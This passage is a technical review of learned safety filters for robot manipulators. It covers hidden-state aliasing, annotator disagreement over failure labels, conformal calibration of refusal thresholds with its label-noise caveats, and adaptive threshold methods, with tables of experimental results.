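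One remedy is to give the robot an infrared camera. Kim and colleagues also tried a cheaper method that needs the infrared camera only during training. The world model receives only colour images but has to learn to reconstruct both the colour and the infrared image, so its latent state must contain some estimate of temperature.

They tested each filter 20 times with a task policy that simply kept the pan on the plate.

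| Filter's input | Infrared reconstructed in training | Pan lifted | Brightness when the filter took over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | No | 15% | 0.59 ± 0.30 |
| Colour and infrared | Yes | 100% | 0.70 ± 0.07 |
| Colour | Yes | 100% | 0.52 ± 0.21 |

The colour-only filter took over before the threshold on average, but its safety policy then usually left the pan where it was. With infrared supervision, the policy learned to lift the pan, but the filter still took over at widely varying temperatures and earlier than necessary.

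The improvement is large, but the arm could only move up and down, so a policy that ignored temperature and always lifted would also have scored 100%.

The result also raises doubts about mutual information as a warning sign. The improved colour-only model's encoder removed 15% of the uncertainty, no more than the encoder of the model that failed. Predictions over 16 steps were a better guide. The improved model's F1 score for future safety was 0.943, close to the 0.986 of the model with an infrared camera.

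A different problem arose in a rice-pouring task with an opaque bottle. A colour camera shows the rice once it is on the table, but not whether the bottle is full or empty before the arm tilts it. Kim and colleagues compared a colour-only model with one that also used touch sensors. The models' F1 scores were almost the same, at 0.988 and 0.991, but when their predictions differed on whether a movement would be safe, the one with touch sensors was right about 75% of the time. Here Kim and colleagues adjusted the filter's threshold and left the training unchanged.

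### Two states with one latent state

A filter can also lose information that the camera did record. Mootz and colleagues point out that a filter gives each action the same verdict in any two states that share a latent state z, so if an action is safe in one state and hazardous in the other, the verdict is wrong for one of them.

Any classifier, safety value or barrier function that receives only the latent state z and the action gives the same output for two states with the same z and action. Either the sensor or the encoder can be at fault. If the two states produce the same observation, every encoder maps them to the same latent state, so only another sensor can distinguish them. If their observations differ, another encoder can recover the difference.

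Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian (2026), in *Latent Safety Filters*, show how a hidden quantity can mislead a filter. In one version of their example, the encoder keeps x₁ and drops x₂, which doubles every second, and the margin is 1 − x₁ − x₂. Two runs start with x₁ = 0, one with x₂ = 0 and the other with x₂ = 0.1. If the controller does nothing, the first run stays safe forever and the second fails after about 3.3 seconds. The latent state stays at 0 in both runs and the world model predicts it perfectly, so a monitor that checks for prediction errors would miss the failure.

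A hidden quantity is less dangerous if it settles down, because the margins of states that share a latent state then differ by a limited amount, which a filter can subtract to be safe. But the correction may be too large to be useful. On the simulated hot plate, the margin 0.8 − heat ranges from 0.8 down to −0.2 for cars that look identical in a single colour image, so a filter using only that image would have to treat every such car as a failure.

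### The overlap as a lower bound on refusals

A small example shows why the overlap, the share of safe transitions whose cell of similar latent states and actions also contains a hazard, is a lower bound on refusals. The following invented data contain 100 safe transitions and 20 hazards:

| Cell | Safe transitions | Hazards | Must a filter that accepts no hazard refuse the cell? |
|---|---|---|---|
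| 1 | 60 | 0 | No |
| 2 | 30 | 2 | Yes |
| 3 | 10 | 8 | Yes |
| 4 | 0 | 10 | Yes |

Cells 2 and 3 contain 40 of the 100 safe transitions, so the overlap is 40%. A filter that makes one decision per cell and accepts no recorded hazards must refuse every cell that contains one, so it refuses at least those 40 safe transitions. A filter that refuses only cells 2, 3 and 4 refuses exactly 40, so the bound cannot be improved. The same argument works for any number of cells.

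A filter that accepts a few hazards can refuse considerably fewer safe transitions. If it accepts cell 2, it misses 2 of 20 hazards but refuses only 10% of safe transitions.

The overlap depends on the size of the cells. It is 100% if one cell holds every transition and the data contain a hazard, and zero if each transition has its own cell. Comparisons between encoders therefore need the same number of cells.

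### Where the labels should enter training

In the earlier maze experiment with the ball and the block, the filter with a separate encoder refused about half as many safe actions as the two filters that used a world model's latent state. To measure the overlap, Mootz and colleagues divided each latent space into 50, 100 or 200 cells and the actions into nine groups, and they found the same pattern.

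| Cells in the latent space | Finished world model | Labels added to its training | Separate encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 97–100% | 100% | 52–54% |
| 100 | 96–97% | 94–96% | 44–46% |
| 200 | 84–86% | 78–81% | 37% |

The finished world model represented scenes that differed only in the block's position almost identically. The median distance between the two latent states of such a pair was about 0.001% of the distance between unrelated hazard scenes. Adding the labels to the training raised this to 1.1%, and with the separate encoder it was 88%. The filter on the finished world model blocked the action in both scenes of 484 pairs and allowed it in both scenes of the other 116.

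The overlap does not fully explain how many safe actions a trained filter refuses. Mootz and colleagues also gave the same kind of classifier the simulator's exact state, which contains everything relevant. At the same rate of missed hazards, it refused 25.9% of safe actions, compared with 16.1% for the separate encoder. So a representation can contain the necessary information in a form that is hard for a small classifier to use. The separate encoder lost its advantage when the filters were allowed to miss 20% of hazards, where all three refused about 4% of safe actions.

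### Where does a failure begin?

Even with better sensors and encoders, someone must decide how much spilling counts as a failure. In the candy-bag experiment, Nakamura and colleagues counted a single Skittle, whereas Kim and colleagues required more than five grains of rice. The choice can change a result. Under a "more than five" rule, at most one of the filtered arm's four spills would have counted as a failure, because the other three were a single Skittle each.

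Other disagreements have no effect on V. In the block-lifting task, a block counted as fallen once it leaned to within 1 radian of the ground, or about 33 degrees from upright. Another annotator might count it as fallen only once it lay flat. A block twice as tall as it is wide tips over beyond about 27 degrees. If nothing can catch it, both annotators have marked states inside the same unsafe set, and without a discount the filter will be the same. The choice of boundary does matter for a cube, which tips over only beyond 45 degrees and so would fall back on its base at 40 degrees.

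Brief contacts are hard to label because people may miss them or disagree about whether they matter. *SafeStage* (2026), a safety benchmark for robot arms, compared automatic labels with human judgements of 240 videos. The reported scores imply only 9 disagreements, but the paper warns that people may overlook brief contacts in video. *SafeManip* (2026) applied automatic safety rules to successful human demonstrations and found violations in 0.73% of the checked instances on one benchmark, compared with 6.6% for robot policies. Human operators sometimes bump into fixtures or put objects down hard. Whether those moments belong in the failure set depends on what the robot's owner will tolerate.

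### How often people disagree

Annotators usually agree when they label whole attempts. In *PROVE* (2026), a second person relabelled 1,000 attempts by mobile robots and agreed with the first on 95.4% of them. An automatic judge agreed with the reference labels on 96.8% of the benchmark. When agreement is this high, some of the judge's remaining errors may be differences of opinion with one annotator rather than mistakes.

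*Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability* (2026) found similar agreement, with 94% of 326 responses matching the researchers' label for success. Much of the disagreement about success concerned a video in which a robot threw a reusable thermos into the rubbish. Viewers could see what had happened but did not all consider it a mistake. *Out of Sight, Out of Mind?* (2026), a study of generated videos, attributes most disagreements to different thresholds, such as how flat a deflated mattress must be, and to different views of which faults matter.

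Annotators who agree that something went wrong may still disagree about when. In *Oops! Predicting Unintentional Action in Video* (2019), people marked the moment when an action in a video started to go wrong, and the median standard deviation of their answers was about half a second. For the simulated car heading straight for a disc, failure becomes unavoidable about 0.52 seconds before contact, so a label half a second early would do little harm. For a touch that lasts a tenth of a second, the same error could put the label on harmless frames.

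Researchers also ask annotators different questions:

- *SAFE* (2025) tells people to mark the moment when they would take over if the failure has no clear starting point.
- *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) asks GPT-5.2 for the first irreversible mistake or the first clearly unrecoverable behaviour.
- *LIBERO-RECOVER* (2026) asks for the first visible failed grasp or placement, or a displacement that invalidates the robot's plan.
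- *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) uses the moment when the responsible mistake becomes apparent, but marks the end of the run if the robot was merely too slow.

In the five-state candy-bag example, annotators asked about unrecoverable behaviour should label the yank, where the unsafe set starts. A cautious person might take over during the slow lift, when the arm can still set the bag down, and that label would be a false failure. The last frame of a slow but harmless run is not in the failure set. Combining such labels in one dataset would mix several definitions, even if every annotator followed the instructions.

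### What averaging two people's labels does

Suppose Anna counts a block as fallen at 33 degrees from upright and Ben only at 80 degrees. With −1 for failure and +1 for safe, their labels combine as follows:

| Tilt from upright | Anna | Ben | Average | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10° | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 50° | −1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| 90° | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

A margin of zero counts as safe, so the average reproduces Ben's more lenient failure set. In practice, a network trained on these averages would output values close to zero for all disputed states, and small errors would determine the sign. Taking the minimum gives Anna's failure set. With several annotators, a state then counts as a failure if any of them considers it one.

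Training on both sets of labels without averaging them can have the opposite effect. Half of the labels in the disputed region are "failure". Under the class-averaged hinge loss, a region counts as a failure if its share of failure labels is higher than the share in the whole dataset. The classifier therefore learns Anna's boundary if it cannot tell the disputed frames apart and fewer than half of all labels are failures. The same two opinions can thus produce either failure set, depending on how the labels are combined, which neither annotator chose.

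If both people give their margins in degrees, 33 − tilt and 80 − tilt, the average crosses zero at 56.5 degrees, where neither of them drew the boundary. If Anna's margin is ten times as steep, the average crosses zero at about 37 degrees, and her opinion counts for more only because of her scale.

### Soft labels and personal boundaries

A soft label keeps the disagreement instead of resolving it. If p is the share of annotators who call a state a failure, one could use the margin

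ℓ = τ − p,

where τ is the share at which the state should count as a failure. Suppose three out of ten people object to one spilled Skittle and nine out of ten object to five. With τ = 0.5, the margins are 0.2 and −0.4. With τ = 0.2, both states are failures. As Agrawal and colleagues showed for their similarity margin, subtracting a constant from ℓ only subtracts it from V, so an engineer could change τ without computing V again.

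No one seems to have tested such a margin in a reachability filter. The closest experiments concern failure detectors. *ActProbe* (2026) compared labels that mark every frame of a failed run as a failure with labels that rise steadily from 0 to 1 during the run. For the policy π0 on familiar tasks, the rising labels improved the detector's score over whole runs from 91.6 to 93.1, but slightly lowered its score after a quarter of the run, from 79.5 to 78.8. The rising labels also measure elapsed time rather than how serious the state is. *RoboFAC* (2025) collects ratings from 0 to 3, but they grade how well a failure description fits a simulated run, not how serious the failure is. It uses them to check how consistent the annotators are and to discard samples rated 0 or 1.

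A robot can also learn a separate boundary for each user. In *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025), one person stops every run that looks unsafe to them, so the learned region reflects that person's judgement. *Safe MPC Alignment with Human Directional Feedback* (2024) updates the robot's constraint when its user corrects a movement, and *Integrating Perceptions* (2025) estimates how close to a robot each person is willing to be. Separate boundaries work for a private kitchen, but a robot that serves several people still needs a rule for combining them.

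A soft label also cannot show why people disagree. If half the annotators mark a failure, it may be that nobody could see whether the gripper touched the bottle, or that everyone saw the touch and half of them consider it harmless. Showing the annotators more evidence can separate the two cases. In *PROVE*, the main annotator could watch a full replay when the final images were ambiguous, and a second camera or a force reading would serve the same purpose. If the annotators then agree, the original image lacked information they needed. If they still disagree, another sensor will not help, and someone has to decide what counts as a failure.

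## Can calibration make up for a poorly learned failure set?

Once people have agreed on what counts as a failure, engineers can measure how often a filter misses failures and make it stricter until misses are rare. Conformal calibration does this with a guarantee that holds for any classifier, even a bad one. But it only moves a threshold, so it doesn't change how the classifier ranks actions by danger, and it relies on labels that may be wrong.

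### Setting a threshold from 99 hazards

Suppose a filter gives every proposed action a danger score, such as −Q, and refuses the action if the score is at or above a threshold τ. A hazard is an action that leads to failure, and δ is the share of hazards we are willing to accept by mistake. Mootz and colleagues choose τ as follows:

1. Train the encoder and the classifier, then leave them unchanged.
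2. Collect n hazards that played no part in the training and compute their danger scores.
3. Sort the scores from lowest to highest.
4. Set τ to the k-th lowest score, where k is δ(n + 1), rounded down.

With 99 calibration hazards and δ = 5%, k = 0.05 · 100 = 5, so τ is the fifth-lowest score. The filter rejects 95 of the 99 hazards.

If a new hazard comes from the same source as the other 99, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the joint ranking. The filter accepts it only if its score is among the five lowest, which has a probability of 5/100. Ties can only lower this probability. The argument holds however good or bad the scores are.

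The proof requires exchangeability, meaning that every order of the 100 scores is equally likely. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, as long as nobody used the calibration hazards to train or choose the score. Ninety-nine successive frames of one spill would not be exchangeable, so Mootz and colleagues took only one hazard from each of 598 recorded episodes. With δ = 2%, their threshold was the 11th-lowest score, and their three filters accepted between 1.8% and 2.1% of the hazards in the test data.

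Since k must be at least 1, a 5% level needs at least 19 hazards and a 1% level needs at least 99. With fewer, the filter has to refuse almost everything. Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2021) prove this in *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction* for warning systems that use only the ranking of the scores. With n unsafe examples and a miss rate of at most δ, such a system raises a false alarm in at least 1 − (n + 1)δ of safe cases. For ten examples and δ = 1%, this bound is 89%.

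### What "on average" means

The 5% is an average over many repetitions of the whole procedure, each with a new set of 99 hazards. An engineer has only one set, and if it happens to contain few hazards that are hard to recognise, the threshold will be too lenient.

*Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* notes that a filter's true miss rate follows a Beta distribution when the scores are independent and continuous. For 99 hazards and a 5% level, the miss rate has a standard deviation of about 2.2 percentage points. About 44% of filters calibrated this way would miss more than 5% of hazards, and nearly 10% would miss more than 8%. A cautious engineer could set the threshold at the second-lowest score instead of the fifth-lowest. The filter would then miss less than 5% of hazards with about 96% confidence, but it would refuse more safe actions.

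The bound also averages over kinds of hazard. If brief touches make up 5% of all hazards, a filter can miss every one of them and still meet the 5% bound. This partly happened in the maze experiment of Mootz and colleagues, where the filter on the finished world model met the bound overall but missed a far larger share of the hazards caused by the block. An engineer can calibrate separately for each kind of hazard and use the strictest threshold, but then each kind needs at least 19 examples.

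### Calibrating a failure set or a decision

In AnySafe, where the failure set consists of states that resemble a user's picture, calibration determines how close the resemblance must be. For the simulated car, Agrawal and colleagues labelled a pair of held-out images as similar if the two positions were within 0.5 metres of each other. They then chose the similarity threshold so that a new similar pair would meet it with a probability of at least 99.5%. For the real arm they used 90%. When they raised this to 99%, the failure set grew and the objects stayed further from the forbidden region.

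This guarantee covers the failure margin but not V. Calibrating V directly would require labels for the unsafe set, so Agrawal and colleagues apply the same threshold to V, plus a fixed extra margin of 0.1. They calibrated the failure margin to miss only 0.5% of similar pairs, but V wrongly accepted 8.2% of unsafe states for a disc of radius 0.5 metres and 14.5% for a disc of radius 0.3 metres.

Mootz and colleagues calibrate the filter's decision itself, because their hazard labels already cover the braking that follows an action. If the filter refuses an action, the ball brakes instead, so a ball that could still stop in time stays safe. The chance that the ball goes in one step from a state where it can stop in time to one where it can't is therefore also at most δ.

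### A bad classifier refuses more safe actions

A classifier that gives every action a random score can still be calibrated to accept only 5% of hazards, but it will then accept only about 5% of safe actions too.

Mootz and colleagues measured this effect for real classifiers in the maze. One classifier received only the ball's position and speed, not the block's position. The table shows the share of safe actions that each filter refused.

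| Classifier's input | δ = 0.5% | δ = 2% | δ = 5% | δ = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position and speed only | 78.0% | 55.6% | 36.5% | 8.2% |
| Finished world model | 55.5% | 30.2% | 19.5% | 4.1% |
| Separate encoder | 24.7% | 16.1% | 11.4% | 4.4% |

The same bound on missed hazards applies to all three rows. In driving experiments, Luo and colleagues likewise found that worse scores led to more false alarms but not more missed hazards.

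### Wrong calibration labels

The guarantee concerns hazards that carry the label "hazard". Suppose the labellers never recognise a share η of the true hazards, such as very light touches. These are missing from the calibration set, so the filter might accept all of them, plus up to δ of the rest. The overall miss rate is then bounded only by

δ(1 − η) + η.

With δ = 5% and η = 10%, the bound is 4.5% + 10% = 14.5%. If the labels came from Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, which missed 43.6% of failed frames in the test described earlier, the bound would be 46%.

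A stricter calibration can compensate for a small η. If η is 2%, an engineer can keep the total below 5% by calibrating at about 3%. If η exceeds 5%, no calibration level can keep the total below 5%.

The worst case for calibration is when labellers overlook hazards because they are hard to see. People and models mostly overlook hazards of this kind, and a classifier trained on their labels learns to give those hazards low danger scores. If labellers overlooked hazards purely at random, the hazards they did label would still be a fair sample and the 5% bound would hold.

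False failures in the calibration set usually have the opposite effect. Let ρ be the share of calibration "hazards" that are really safe actions. Let F_h be the share of true hazards that score below τ, and F_s the share of these mislabelled safe actions that do. Calibration makes the mixture of the two equal to about δ:

(1 − ρ)F_h + ρF_s ≈ δ.

The true miss rate is therefore F_h ≈ (δ − ρF_s)/(1 − ρ). If δ and ρ are both 5% and 70% of the mislabelled actions score below the threshold, the filter misses only 1.6% of true hazards. The mislabelled actions fill most of the lowest places in the ranking and pull the threshold down, so the filter also refuses more safe actions.

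In the worst case, the classifier scores the mislabelled actions as more dangerous than real hazards. F_s is then zero, but the miss rate rises only to 5.3%. False failures can thus make a filter much stricter but only slightly more lenient. In *Adaptive conformal classification with noisy labels*, Sesia, Wang and Tong (2023) prove more generally that the guarantee still holds under random labelling errors if examples of the class in question tend to score as more typical of it than other examples do.

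Einbinder, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction is Robust to Label Noise*, found a similar asymmetry in a simulated classification task with ten classes. They set their method to include the correct class in its answer 90% of the time. When they replaced 5% of the labels at random, the rate rose to about 94%. When they relabelled the rarest classes as the most common one, it fell below 90%. A missed failure is also a rare case labelled as the common one, so their argument that users can generally ignore label noise is risky advice for a safety filter.

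They also give a correction for noise of known size. The printed version raises the permitted error level. This is almost certainly a misprint, because the level has to fall to allow for the noise.

Other methods correct for labelling errors more precisely. Sesia and colleagues estimate how far the errors have shifted the result and use this estimate to adjust the threshold. *Conformal Prediction of Classifiers with Many Classes based on Noisy Labels* (2025) recovers the threshold that clean labels would have given, if the noise level is known. Both methods assume that the chance of a labelling error depends only on the true label, not on the image. This assumption fails if a labeller overlooks light touches but notices toppled bottles.

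### A filter changes the robot's behaviour

Even with perfect labels, the hazards a robot meets in use may differ from those in the calibration set. Mootz and colleagues calibrated on random actions, whereas a planner chooses actions for a purpose. Their bound does not cover the actions a planner proposes, and they leave that extension to future work.

The filter adds to the problem because its interventions put the robot in situations it would not otherwise have reached, and the calibration data may contain nothing like them. Some filters also search for a replacement action, and this search favours actions wrongly classified as safe, as in the earlier example with 20 ways to fail.

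The bound also covers only a single decision, so the chance of a miss grows over an episode. If the task policy proposes ten hazards and the filter accepts each with a probability of 5%, independently of the others, there is a 40% chance of at least one miss. To limit that chance to 5% whether or not the misses are independent, an engineer would have to calibrate at 0.5%. This requires at least 199 hazards for calibration, and in the maze even the filter with the separate encoder would then refuse 24.7% of safe actions instead of 11.4%.

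Misses may also happen at the same time. Luo and colleagues point out that this matters little to a driver who will have at most one collision, but matters to a company whose whole fleet might miss the same danger on the same day.

*Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* obtains a bound for whole runs by calibrating on the last state of each failed run, where a person stopped the robot. A new state triggers an alert if it is close enough to one of these flagged states. A failed run with no alerts had none at its last state, so the bound for single states also covers the run. The method sets its distance threshold from the distances between the flagged states, so it doesn't need to hold any of them back for calibration.

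In one simulation, a quadcopter collided with obstacles in 52% of flights. With 25 flagged states and a permitted miss rate of 20%, the theory limits collisions without warning to about 10% of flights. The quadcopter had no collisions in 50 test flights with the warning system.

The bound counts an alert at the last state as a success, even if it comes too late to act on. The person therefore has to stop the robot early enough during labelling to leave time to act. The guarantee also assumes that the robot follows its original policy, so it holds until the first alert but doesn't cover what happens if the robot then takes evasive action and continues.

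### Adjusting the threshold while the robot moves

Adaptive conformal inference does not require exchangeable data because it adjusts the threshold as errors occur. *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai, 2026) applies it to latent safety filters in a method called ACoFi.

After each step, ACoFi compares the value Q that the filter gave to the action with R, the value from the right-hand side of the discounted safety Bellman equation once the next observation is available. The overestimate is max{Q − R, 0}. ACoFi collects these overestimates and uses a quantile q of them as a buffer. It accepts the task policy's next action only if

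Q > q + γε + (1 − γ)ℓ,

where ε is a small fixed threshold. The quantile is the one at level 1 − α_t, and α_t changes after every step:

α_{t+1} = α_t + λ(α − err_t).

Here err_t is 1 if the latest overestimate exceeded the buffer and 0 otherwise, α is the target error rate, and λ sets how fast α_t adjusts. In the car experiment, Huriot and colleagues used α = 0.2 and λ = 0.05. An error then lowers α_t by 0.04, which makes the filter stricter, and each step without an error raises it by 0.01. These changes cancel out when one step in five is an error.

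Over T steps, the average error rate differs from α by at most (max{α_1, 1 − α_1} + λ)/(λT). If α_1 is also 0.2, the difference is at most 2.8 percentage points after 600 steps, but it can be up to 34 points after 50. The bound also does not restrict when the errors occur, so they could all fall in the few seconds that matter.

The next table compares ACoFi, with α = 0.2, to a filter with a fixed threshold. In the car task, the car had to avoid two obstacles, and in some runs random disturbances changed its speed and steering. CarGoal is a navigation task with fixed and movable obstacles. A violation is a step at which the learned V is below ε in the car task or below zero in CarGoal.

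| Task and measure | Fixed threshold | ACoFi |
|---|---|---|
| Car, violations in about 600 steps | 1.2 | 0.0 |
| Car, steps under the safety policy | 10.2 | 22.3 |
| Disturbed car, violations in about 600 steps | 3.4 | 2.4 |
| Disturbed car, steps under the safety policy | 18.2 | 25.7 |
| CarGoal, violations in 1,000 steps | 140.1 | 36.0 |
| CarGoal, steps under the safety policy | 435.0 | 424.4 |
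| CarGoal, goals reached | 1.16 | 1.20 |

For the car, ACoFi intervened more often, so a higher fixed threshold might have worked equally well. The CarGoal result is stronger evidence for the method, because ACoFi reduced violations by about three quarters without intervening more often. Without a filter, though, the robot reached 5.92 goals on average.

Huriot and colleagues count violations with the learned V, not collisions with obstacles. They also took the margin ℓ from true distances, so their experiments did not test the effect of labelling errors. If a learned margin consistently overlooks one kind of spill, ACoFi could miss it too, as could the Bellman-equation check described earlier. ACoFi would then record no errors, and its buffer would shrink.

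### Fixed thresholds and hand audits

A fixed positive threshold on V, like the ones Nakamura and colleagues used, is a simpler buffer. It corrects for errors no larger than the threshold, but the largest error is usually unknown, and the threshold is hard to interpret without the scale of V. Huriot and colleagues used 0.1 for the car, whose V ranged from −7.5 to 27.5.

A fixed threshold can also come with a statistical guarantee if someone tests it on fresh hazards. If the filter refuses all of 59 independent hazards, its miss rate is below 5% with 95% confidence. Luo and colleagues use a general inequality that would require about 600 hazards here, and they present needing fewer as a major advantage of conformal calibration. However, that inequality is very loose when misses are rare. Conformal calibration can work with 19 hazards, but the test with 59 gives confidence in one particular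 filter rather than in an average over many.

No threshold can correct the order in which a classifier ranks actions. In the earlier example with the patterned cloth, the action that spills the candy has a learned value of 0.7 and the safe one has 0.4. A threshold of 0.5 would reject the safe action and accept the spill. Raising it to 0.8 would reject both and hand control to the safety policy, which would also spill the candy. The bound of Mootz and colleagues avoids this problem because their fallback is braking, which does not depend on the classifier.

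To find such mistakes, someone has to check the labels. In the earlier example of 10,000 frames with 200 failures, Gemini would label 9,417 frames safe, and 87 of those would be failures. A person who checks 300 of the frames labelled safe at random will find about three missed failures. These show what kind of failure the labels omit, and people can then relabel the data and retrain the classifier, which does change the ranking. But three cases are too few to measure η well, since a 95% confidence interval would run from roughly 15% to 70%.

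For an obvious failure like spilled candy, it may be easier to label the whole calibration set by hand and use a vision-language model only for the training labels. At seven seconds per trajectory, labeling 99 spills takes about 12 minutes. The number of spills is the tighter limit, because Nakamura and colleagues staged only 150, and any spill used for calibration can't be used for training. Setting aside 19 would be enough for a 5% level, but there would be a 14% chance that the resulting filter misses more than 10% of hazards.
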